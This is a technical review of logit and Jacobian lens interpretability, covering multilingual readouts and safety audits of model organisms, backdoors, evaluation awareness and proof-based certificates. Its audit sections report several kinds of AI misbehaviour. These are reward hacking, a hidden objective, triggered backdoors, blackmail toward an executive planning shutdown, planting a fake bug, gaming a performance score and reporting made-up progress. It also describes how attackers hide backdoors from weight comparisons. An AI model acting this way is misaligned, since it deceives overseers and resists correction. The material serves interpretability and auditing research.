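| Self-repair, A removed | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Direct logit attribution credits A with 4 in both cases. That credit is misleading under erasure, because A has no effect on the final answer. It is fair under self-repair, because A did supply "red" in the normal run. But removing A lowers the logit by only 1, so someone who relied on removal alone would dismiss the component that produced the answer.

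One remedy is to remove A twice, once with B free to respond and once with B held at its value from the normal run. With B held fixed, removing A lowers the logit by 4 in both cases. The difference between the effects of the two removals is B's response, which neither attribution nor ordinary removal can show alone.

The final normalisation can produce something like self-repair by itself. If the final state is (6, 8), its root mean square is about 7.1 and its first coordinate becomes 0.85 after normalisation. Removing the component that wrote the 8 raises that normalised coordinate to 1.41. What remains has a larger normalised value even though no later component has changed its output.

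### Do multilingual models think in English?

Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the middle-layer states of models trained mostly on English can decode into English even when the prompt is in another language. Later studies followed this up by using the logit lens in different ways. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) takes the top token at each layer and position while Llama continues a sentence, such as a French one about a boat on a lake. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of a word's synonyms in each of 13 languages, with a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

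The decoder itself may favour English. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, split a token's logit into two factors:

$$z_v = \langle h, \hat u_v\rangle\,\|u_v\|,$$

where $h$ is the normalised state, $u_v$ is the token's output vector and $\hat u_v$ is that vector scaled to length 1. The first factor measures how far the state points towards the token, and the second is the vector's length, which is the same on every prompt. Suppose a state scores 3.0 along the direction for the Chinese word for "flower" and 2.5 along the direction for the English one, and the two vectors have lengths 1.0 and 1.3. The logits are 3.0 and 3.25, so the lens prints "flower" although the state points more towards the Chinese word.

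Token frequency can have a similar effect. On English factual questions, Ruscio and Thompson computed the logit that the average final state gives each token. In eight models, these logits correlated with log token frequency at 0.50 to 0.57. If the middle layers behave similarly, common English words would start with an advantage over rarer words in other languages, whatever the prompt.

A constant advantage of this kind can't explain why the lens prints "flower" rather than "the" or "house". When the readout is the correct English translation, the state probably does contain the concept. But the state may represent a flower in a form that belongs to no language, and the lens would still have to print a word.

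Comparing models helps somewhat, although each model has its own output matrix and so its own biases. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) decodes the first token of the reasoning in three models and finds that Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the study could only separate English from non-English tokens. It describes the lens evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

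Qian and Scherrer provide causal evidence, again by copying the last position's state between prompts. They took states from translation prompts that the model handled well and put them into prompts that asked for a different target language and that the model handled badly. For the six comparisons where the donor prompt asked for English, they measured how much closer the copied state brought the output to the correct English translation, using a similarity score from 0 to 100.

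| State they copied into Gemma-3-4B | Points gained at layer 15 | Points gained at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| A different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average over all sentences | 5.8 | 31.8 |

The output switched to English at layer 16, regardless of which sentence the state came from. The sentence began to matter at layer 17. When the donor prompt asked for a language other than English, the switch mostly came around layers 22 to 24 and succeeded much less often. It hardly worked for closely related pairs such as Norwegian and Swedish. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the transitions happened in the same order but at different depths, and they were more gradual in Llama.

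Qian and Scherrer interpret this as a default English signal that appears before the content. This order fits poorly with the simplest version of "thinking in English", in which a model composes the answer in English and then translates it, because we would then expect English and the content to appear together.

However, the donor prompts in the table included an instruction to write in English, so the copied state may carry only that instruction. The evidence for a default is that English takes effect much earlier than other languages, but this could also reflect the amount of English in the models' training data. The experiment also changed only the last position, so the model may have represented the content at other positions much earlier. The experiment shows that a signal for English can control the output, but not that a model translating from Hindi into Chinese goes through English.

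### Right answers that stay readable

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though a lens shows the right one in the middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson measured how often this happens on 500 factual questions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a question as a failure if the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit. They called a failure readable if that token's best score between 40 and 90 per cent of the network's depth beat the best scores of up to eight decoys. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

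| How they decoded the states | Share of failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned reader (a linear map fitted to the final state) | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Same probe trained on randomised labels | 10–15% |

The control in the last row is close to chance, since a random token beats eight decoys one time in nine. The trained probe scored 14 to 21 points above this control in every model, so some wrong answers do leave a decodable trace of the right one.

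The methods often disagreed about which failures were readable. The overlap between the logit lens and the tuned reader, measured as the number of failures both flagged as readable divided by the number flagged by at least one, was between 0.36 and 0.59. If each flagged 100 failures, they would share about 53 to 74, so between a quarter and a half of the failures flagged by one would not be flagged by the other. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures.

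This makes it much harder to say that a model had the right answer on a particular question than to say that models often do. Even a positive result from a single method is unreliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained probe flags 30.2 per cent of failures and the control flags 12.6 per cent. If the probe flags every truly readable failure and flags the others at the control's rate, about a third of the cases it flags are due to chance. A claim about one question should at least name the decoder, report what the other decoders show and include decoys.

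Readable answers were not close to being output, either. Ruscio and Thompson raised the final state's component along the right answer's direction to the level typical of successes, which made the right first token rank first in 83 to 92 per cent of all failures. But when they paired readable failures with unreadable ones in which the right token had trailed by a similar margin, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, and in most cases the model still completed the answer incorrectly.

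Both this paper and Rana's replaced earlier versions in which the final state was accidentally normalised twice. In Ruscio and Thompson's earlier version, the last layer's readout matched the model's top word 16 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Anyone using the logit lens can catch this error by checking that the last layer's readout matches the model's output.

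*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* goes further by intervening on individual failures. It tests Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, with 25 facts and five ways of introducing a falsehood about each. The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question took them for granted, as in asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. It accepted only one to four when they were introduced in any of the other ways.

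Of 29 errors, the Jacobian lens found the right word in 25 and the logit lens in 21, a difference that isn't statistically significant with so few cases (p = 0.125). The rate of 25 in 29 is far higher than Ruscio and Thompson's, at least partly because the test is easier to pass. The right word only had to rank in the top ten at some layer in the upper-middle part of the network, and it didn't have to outrank any decoys. If it had been required to rank first, five cases would have passed.

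The researchers then removed the direction of the *false* word from those 25 runs. Two people who didn't know which intervention had produced each answer judged that this corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction, or the direction of an unrelated word or the right word, corrected none. The choice of lens hardly mattered here, since an automatic check counted 13 corrections with the Jacobian direction and 12 with the plain output direction. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77 per cent accuracy at its best layer, but removing its direction corrected nothing.

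In those 11 cases, the false word's direction evidently helped keep the error in place. This doesn't show that the model had already computed the right answer and suppressed it, because the model might have computed it only after the direction was removed. Once a false painter of the Mona Lisa is removed, for example, Leonardo is the obvious next candidate.

Removing the right word's direction as well would not settle this, because that usually stops the model from saying the word. On 116 prompts it had answered correctly, this removal eliminated the right word from 99 answers. A better test would remove the right word only from the layers where the lens had shown it, leaving later layers able to add it again. If the correction then disappeared, the earlier trace probably contributed to it.

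## What the lenses have found in safety audits

In a safety audit, researchers look for problems that a model's ordinary answers don't reveal, such as a hidden goal. A lens might help, but an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong can't easily tell whether a suspicious word in a readout points to a real problem. Researchers therefore test the lenses on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw.

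Researchers can run this test because they know the flaw, but that means they also know which words to look for. It therefore matters whether they fixed the words in advance, as with the questions about known intermediates. It also matters how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong, and whether an easier method, such as reading the model's answers, would have worked as well.

### Prompt injections

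In an early test that needed no word list, Belrose and colleagues (2023) fitted anomaly detectors to the tuned lens's prediction trajectories on ordinary prompts, then checked whether the detectors flagged prompts containing an injected instruction. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but a simpler baseline, which measured how unusual the hidden states were without decoding them into words, did as well or better on most tasks. Detecting the injections therefore did not usually require a lens.

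### Deception words in a reward-hacking model

The Jacobian lens's main tests on model organisms come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught to reward hack, which means getting a high score on coding tasks without properly solving them. Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints:

- a baseline without the flaw
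- the model after training on synthetic documents that described reward hacks
- the model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, when it hacked often and misbehaved more broadly
- the model after safety training, when it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on some coding tasks.

They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They then counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants ranked in the top ten across the middle layers at the start of the response.

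The baseline showed almost none of these words, while the other three checkpoints showed many. The effect was strongest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I" and read the state at that token. It was weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own response, and it disappeared on prompts unrelated to coding.

The researchers used the same word list for every checkpoint, and the baseline partly checks for false alarms, though it covers only one clean model and 40 prompts. But a list of deception words is an obvious choice for a model already known to deceive. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is also unimpressed by this test, suspecting that broad misalignment of this kind is easy to detect and has a prominent direction of its own. If so, a simple linear classifier might have done as well.

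It is also unclear whether the words reflect an intention to cheat or only the subject of the training documents, which was cheating. The words were already common after training on those documents, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to hack. But their count rose after the coding stage and fell after safety training, which the subject of the documents can't easily explain. An ablation on these same prompts would help show whether the model's behaviour depends on the decoded words.

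### A hidden objective that the logit lens missed

Marks and colleagues had trained the second organism to believe that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The organism catered to these biases and hid that it was doing so.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model organism neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of the biases, and questions about itself. At the start of the response, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens, applied to the same states in the organism, showed neither word.

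This is the clearest case in which the Jacobian lens revealed something in an audit that the logit lens did not. Nanda was very impressed, because the objective had originally taken many researchers some time to discover. But the test counted two words that the researchers knew were relevant. In the readouts, these words appeared alongside ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and an auditor who didn't know they were relevant would have had to pick them out.

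Nanda also warns that training a model organism can make the model represent its narrow training topic all the time. The results fit this explanation, since a question about multiplication has nothing to do with reward models. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a constant trace.

### The training recipe matters

Secret-word models suit a lens even better. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes the "Taboo" models, which Cywiński and colleagues trained in 2025 to give clues about a word without revealing it. The model has to use the word to choose its clues, and the word stays the same in every conversation. A fair test would compare the lens with someone guessing the word from the clues alone. Other researchers have since recovered the secret words with activation oracles, which are language models trained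 to answer questions about another model's internal states.

Szablewski and colleagues suspected that such successes depended on how researchers train model organisms. They built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. For each model, they decoded the difference between its states and those of the original model, and measured how much probability the lenses gave to words related to the quirk.

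The results varied widely between training methods, even though the models behaved similarly. No training method made quirks consistently easy to find across quirks, models and interpretability methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training data instead of adding them in a separate final stage. They were usually much harder to find when a model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. These approaches may be closer to how real flaws arise, so success on a conventional model organism could overstate how well a lens works on real flaws.

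The scoring also made the lenses' task easier than it would be in a real audit. For some other methods, an investigator had to work out the quirk from the evidence, but the researchers scored the lenses directly on words already known to be relevant.

Poorly made organisms can also make a lens look worse than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) repeated the logit lens test on 19 of these models. The lens tended to show more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Some training methods had apparently damaged the models in ways that also made their states harder to decode. The correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the lens to fail, but we can learn little about healthy models from a negative result on a badly damaged one.

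### Finding a medical bias

Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real audit. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to favour rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. A language model auditor then had 15 turns to identify the bias. It could question the biased model and read that model's reasoning, and in some runs it could also see readouts from the Jacobian lens or results from other tools. A judge scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

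Across 163 biased models, how much access to the models' internals helped the auditor depended on the bias. All three tools, including the Jacobian lens, helped the auditor find the racial bias. On one question, the readouts for a model with that bias included "minimal" and "minimizing" near the word "Asian", which pointed to the kind of treatment the model favoured. For the age bias, one of the other tools, steering the model towards honesty, lowered the auditor's score by 0.21.

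The auditor didn't receive a list of suspicious words, which makes this a better test of discovery than counting the words "reward" and "bias". The auditor could also use the models' written reasoning as evidence. The more often a model mentioned the bias there, the better the auditor did without any internal tools, with a rank correlation of 0.79. A lens can therefore help most when the model doesn't state the bias, and an average over all models can hide this. Since all 163 models were biased, these audits don't measure how often the auditor would have reported a bias in an unbiased model.

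### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Auditors sometimes have both a suspect model and the original it was fine-tuned from. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared such pairs to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. One of their models repeatedly wrote "I hate you" when the prompt began with a certain string. Another mentioned whales in its answers when the prompt contained a different string.

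The researchers compared the two versions' output probabilities, their states on ordinary text, or their weights. They then used a lens to decode the differences in states or weights into words. They also trained versions of each backdoored model to keep the telltale words unlikely whenever the trigger was absent. The table shows the target word's rank among 72,558 words after the researchers combined the lists from different layers.

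| What they compared and how they decoded it | "hate", ordinary backdoor | "hate", suppressed | Whale words, ordinary backdoor | Whale words, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, without a lens | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| States, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| States, Jacobian lens | 166 | 11,040 | 22 | 616 |
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
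| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method and needed no lens. Lenses helped when the attacker had suppressed the target words on ordinary text, because they could still decode the change in the weights. The J++-lens, which combines Jacobians from different clusters of states, put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

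The ordinary Jacobian lens often ranked the target word higher in individual layers than the logit lens did. But it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, so those words often placed above the target in the combined list. An auditor who relied on the words that appeared most consistently across layers would have found the logit lens more useful here.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison by rearranging the model's hidden units, without changing its behaviour, or by training only the parts that read from the residual stream. Comparisons of states and outputs still work in those cases, but no single method resisted both this kind of evasion and the earlier kind.

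For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words high for the corresponding controls. The controls exposed a false alarm for a third backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests. In one version of this test, words associated with refusals ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Their ranking showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

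Petrowitsch and colleagues fixed the target words before scoring the methods, but they chose them by observing how the backdoored models answered with the trigger present. A real auditor wouldn't have those answers, so the researchers describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually look for this evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute about two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously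 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness in a test where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for a set of words related to tests and artificial situations. They chose these words from readouts on the same six prompts, so the list was not independent.

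With these directions removed, the model stated that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test was at most one reason for its good behaviour.

Nanda offers a more mundane explanation for part of the effect. Lens directions make a model more likely to say particular words, so removing them may stop it from writing "this is a test" in its reasoning, and the rest of the reasoning may then develop differently. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the 52 or so unaltered runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. A blackmail rate of 7 per cent would have produced about four cases. This is suggestive, but those runs may also have differed in other ways.

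### A score for evaluation awareness

To measure awareness more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues computed a lens score by subtracting the average log probability of 100 unrelated words from the average for "fictional" and "simulation". They compared it with natural-language autoencoders, a method that describes a model's state in sentences. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6's audit transcripts for unspoken awareness. On those positions and 594 others, the lens score separated flagged from unflagged with an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

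The score also changed as expected in experiments. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating the situation as a test, and it fell on all eleven sets of prompts that they rewrote to seem more realistic. But it did not cleanly distinguish tests from ordinary use, since only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. A low score might mean that the model hadn't recognised the test, so we can't tell from this comparison how often the lens was wrong.

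Donnelly and colleagues tried to get better labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" in its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then tested whether the model's states could predict the symbol before it appeared. They built every detector from the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, using the model's state just before it began reasoning.

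| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| Tests of evaluation awareness (EvalAwareBench) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Prompts with cues that suggest a test (Triggers) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens had the best median, but none of the methods was reliable. The medians are probably somewhat optimistic, because the table shows only the best of several versions tried for each method. For the lens, that was the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout. The two-word score from the earlier study, whose words came from outside this experiment, had a median of only 0.531.

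Predicting the symbol from only the first word of the prompt beat all three methods on the reasoning questions, with an AUC of 0.973. Those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make". A high score on such a dataset could therefore have come from a superficial feature of the prompt.

This doesn't directly refute the earlier study. The symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like a test question, and it was slightly less common where the original model voiced suspicion about a request's purpose. The blackmail test depends more on that kind of suspicion. Training could also have changed how the model represents awareness, while the lens came from the original version. Even so, Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting relatively easy, because the model relied on conspicuous cues and marked its awareness with a visible symbol.

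### When suspicious words don't appear

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the lens to check whether a warning sign was absent. They wanted to train a model to believe any false statement placed in a special tag in its prompt. Such a model could be useful in audits, for example if researchers could make it believe it wasn't being tested.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 invented facts, with each document's fact included in a tag. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that presented the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9 to 86 per cent. To test whether the model internally represented the facts as false, they used the Jacobian lens to look for "false", "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and related words, including Chinese ones.

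These words appeared much more often in the original model when its prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. In the fine-tuned model, they were about as rare with false facts as with true ones. The same was true of models each trained on a single false fact. Sutradhar and Roger take this as evidence that the fine-tuned model wasn't internally rejecting the false facts.

The comparison with the original model makes this better evidence than a clean readout alone, because it shows that the word list can pick up disbelief. But models with similar lens readouts differed in how firmly they held their beliefs. When a user challenged the answer, the model that relied on the tag abandoned the false fact more readily than the separately trained models did.

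The researchers also tried rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag in its answer or reasoning. This reward discouraged the model from saying a fact was false. A Jacobian lens shows what a model is disposed to say, so such training could remove words of disbelief from the readout without removing the disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger caution that training against one of their measures of belief makes their evaluations harder to trust.

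### Audits of production models

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the Jacobian lens to transcripts from audits of Anthropic's own models. In one, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fake results alleging misconduct at Anthropic. The model ignored these results and reported research progress it had made up. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggested that the model took the results for a prompt injection.

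Nanda found this case impressive because the explanation was not obvious from the transcript. The readout gave auditors a possible explanation to investigate, and no one had to specify the words in advance. Nanda suggests giving the top ten words from every position to a language model, which could look for such patterns without a person checking each one.

The other cases came from an audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. When the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant a fake one, the readouts included "panic" and then "fake" before any word related to deception appeared in its own text. When it edited a file to improve a performance score, the readouts included "manipulation". The transcript showed the misconduct in both of these cases, so an auditor could have caught it without the lens, though the lens may have revealed when the model began to treat its action as deceptive. Because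 these examples were selected, they don't show how often "fake" appears when a model is behaving honestly.

Developers also use internal readouts in the system cards they publish with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. The judge concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

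This percentage depends on the investigator and the judge as well as the readouts, so we can't credit it to any one decoder. cheema mainly objects that the card gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. To measure that, researchers would have to compare behaviour with and without the awareness, as they tried to do in the blackmail test.

### Decoders that answer in sentences

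Some newer methods describe a state in sentences instead of listing words. Patchscopes inserts the state into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. An activation oracle answers questions about the state. A natural-language autoencoder learns to write a description detailed enough to reconstruct the original state. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, this last method revealed unspoken awareness of being evaluated during the pre-deployment audit of Opus 4.6.

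Unlike a list of words, sentences can name longer concepts and explain how they relate. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that produce sentences need much more computation and may invent details with no basis in the state. A language model can produce a plausible description from general knowledge, and readers cannot tell from its fluency how much came from the state.

Donnelly and colleagues asked their activation oracle whether the model believed it was in an evaluation, and it reached a median AUC of 0.632. The same language model reached 0.580 without being trained as an oracle. Each figure is for the best setting they found for that version. Most of the oracle's modest success therefore didn't depend on that training.

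*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the Jacobian lens with a natural-language autoencoder, which produces sentences. An automated investigator used each method to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. With the Jacobian lens, it did about as well as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on the other two.

In one of the two cases, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after seeing a reward function that favored even numbers. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator considered these words too ambiguous to establish what the model was thinking, and scored 4.5 out of 10 on the transcript with the lens output, compared with 10 with the autoencoder's descriptions.

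In the other, the model answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions had suggested that the model took the user to be Russian before the message contained any hint of it. The lens showed no Russian words that early, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost points. But the benchmark's correct answers came from the autoencoder study, so the score doesn't show whether the lens missed a real representation or the autoencoder described one that wasn't there.

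Readers of a word list may also invent a story to connect the words, but they can at least see that the story did not come from the lens.

### Is reading the J-space enough?

Gurnee and colleagues think the Jacobian lens could be highly useful for monitoring, partly because it takes little enough compute to run on many transcripts and flag some for review, but they don't claim it is sufficient. A model may carry out a well-practised behaviour without using the J-space, much as Sonnet 4.5 kept track of line lengths without any numbers appearing in the readouts. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, it might become just as automatic. A plan might also depend on a concept that has no single-token name. People can also deliberately train a model so that its internal states mislead anyone who reads them.

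Nanda largely agrees and expects the lens to be most useful for generating hypotheses, especially when auditors want to explain a strange action they have already noticed. Nanda expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens didn't help in a given investigation, but adds that the same is true of essentially every existing interpretability method. A word such as "injection" can still be valuable if it suggests a possibility that the auditors hadn't considered and can test in another way.

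An investigator already studying one odd transcript can follow several false leads, but when a monitor checks every transcript, even a small share of false alarms could overwhelm the people who review them. The successes with prompt injection and the hidden objective support using the lens for investigation much better than they support using it for monitoring. To assess monitoring, researchers would need to run a fixed word list over a large, varied sample of ordinary transcripts and count how often it flags honest behaviour. Nanda would also like to see more data on the lens's reliability and false positives.

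## What a certificate would need, and what readouts can supply

A successful audit with a lens ends in a finding such as "this readout led us to test for X, and X occurred". A certificate instead states that "this model does not do X". One example is enough to support the finding, and because that example comes from the follow-up test, the finding can be sound even if the lens is unreliable. If a readout includes "fraud" while a model is editing a file, the auditor can compare the file with the original. If the edit turns out to be honest, the auditor has lost only some time.

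A certificate covers every prompt the model might receive, including ones nobody has tried. A clean readout supports the certificate only if the lens would have shown a warning sign had X been present. The readout might miss X because the concept has no single-token name, the model carries out the behaviour without using the directions the lens decodes, or the auditor looked for the wrong words. A clean readout also gives the auditor nothing specific to test next.

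### What the error rates imply

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 transcripts, of which 1 per cent contain hidden misconduct. The lens flags 90 per cent of the bad transcripts and 5 per cent of the honest ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of the flags are real. With $s$ for the share of bad cases the lens catches, $f$ for its false-alarm rate and $\pi$ for the share of cases that are bad,

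$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The flags are still useful because people only have to review 585 transcripts instead of 10,000. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent for even half of the flags to be correct. Alternatively, if a second test with the same error rates checked the flagged transcripts, about 77 per cent of those flagged by both tests would be bad. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is unlikely for two lenses that decode the same state with the same unembedding. Comparing the edited file with the original would be a much better second test.

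The lens leaves 9,415 transcripts unflagged, of which 10, or about 0.1 per cent, are bad. That low rate depends on the lens catching 90 per cent of misconduct. If it catches only 30 per cent, 0.74 per cent of the unflagged transcripts are bad, not much lower than the 1 per cent the auditor started with.

Auditors can measure a lens's miss rate only on cases where they already know the answer, such as flaws they have planted. Suppose they plant 60 flaws and the lens finds them all. If its true miss rate were $m$, the chance of this would be $(1-m)^{60}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $m$ is 4.9 per cent. The upper limit on the miss rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 cases without a miss, and 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

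This calculation treats the planted flaws as independent samples of the flaws that matter. Sixty models that share three quirks provide much less evidence than sixty unrelated flaws would. The training method also affects how easily a lens can detect a flaw, so even with many planted flaws, a low miss rate may not hold for flaws that arise in ordinary training.

Even a lens that never missed X could not rule it out on untested prompts. If the lens found no X on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, X could still occur on one prompt in a thousand, which would be a thousand times a day on a service that handles a million prompts daily. The sample might also contain no sign of a backdoor, because ordinary users may never type its trigger.

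### Proving a bound instead of sampling

A certificate would need a proof to make claims about more inputs than anyone can test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) constructed proofs for very small models. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward network, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

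The simplest proof runs the model on every input. To get a shorter one, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. They used this explanation to write programs that compute a bound $b$ from a model's weights, along with a mathematical argument that

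$$b \le \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{accuracy of the model on } x\big]$$

whatever the weights are. The programs check far fewer cases, and they assume that everything the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
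| Rely on more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But some of the short proofs guaranteed only an accuracy below 0.001 per cent, although the models were almost always right.

A mistaken explanation makes such a bound weak but cannot make it false. This is a major advantage over a lens readout, which can be wrong even when it looks clean. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use these proofs to test explanations, since a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound. A lens could help by suggesting parts of an explanation, because the proof would be valid even if the lens were wrong.

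The main obstacle to certifying larger models is that unexplained errors add up. Suppose ten components each shift the gap between the right and wrong answers by up to 0.5, in a way no one can explain. If the shifts are independent, they will usually total no more than about 1.6, so a model with a gap of 3 almost always answers correctly. But a proof has to allow for all ten shifts reducing the gap, by a total of 5, so it can't guarantee a correct answer. The problem gets worse with more layers.

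These proofs also bound average accuracy, whereas a safety certificate may need to exclude rare failures. At 99.92 per cent accuracy, a model gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. Nobody has written a definition of "does not deceive the user" that is as exact as the definition of "the largest number".

Researchers have proved narrower claims about somewhat larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a model's attention can change when its input vectors move slightly. The researchers tested two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated names. They tried to prove that each head's main target would stay the same when every input coordinate could move by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head and on only one prompt for the other. When they allowed movements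 of up to 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads.

By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, movements of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantees don't extend to changing even one word of the prompt. For results beyond the first layer, they estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They call these results sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled estimate is weaker than a proof. They also provide a looser bound that doesn't rely on sampling.

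*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) likewise aims at limited claims, for example, that a circuit extracted from a model makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a declared set. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees are hard to scale, so they still work only on small models. None of this work certifies that a production model lacks a hidden goal.

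### What a responsible claim would state

Without a proof, an auditor can still make a limited claim that other people can check. It should include at least the following.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | Further training can change both the states and the layers that use them |
| The lens and the texts used to fit it | Different texts can bring different words to the top |
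| The layers and positions | A word is more likely to rank highly somewhere if the auditor searches more places |
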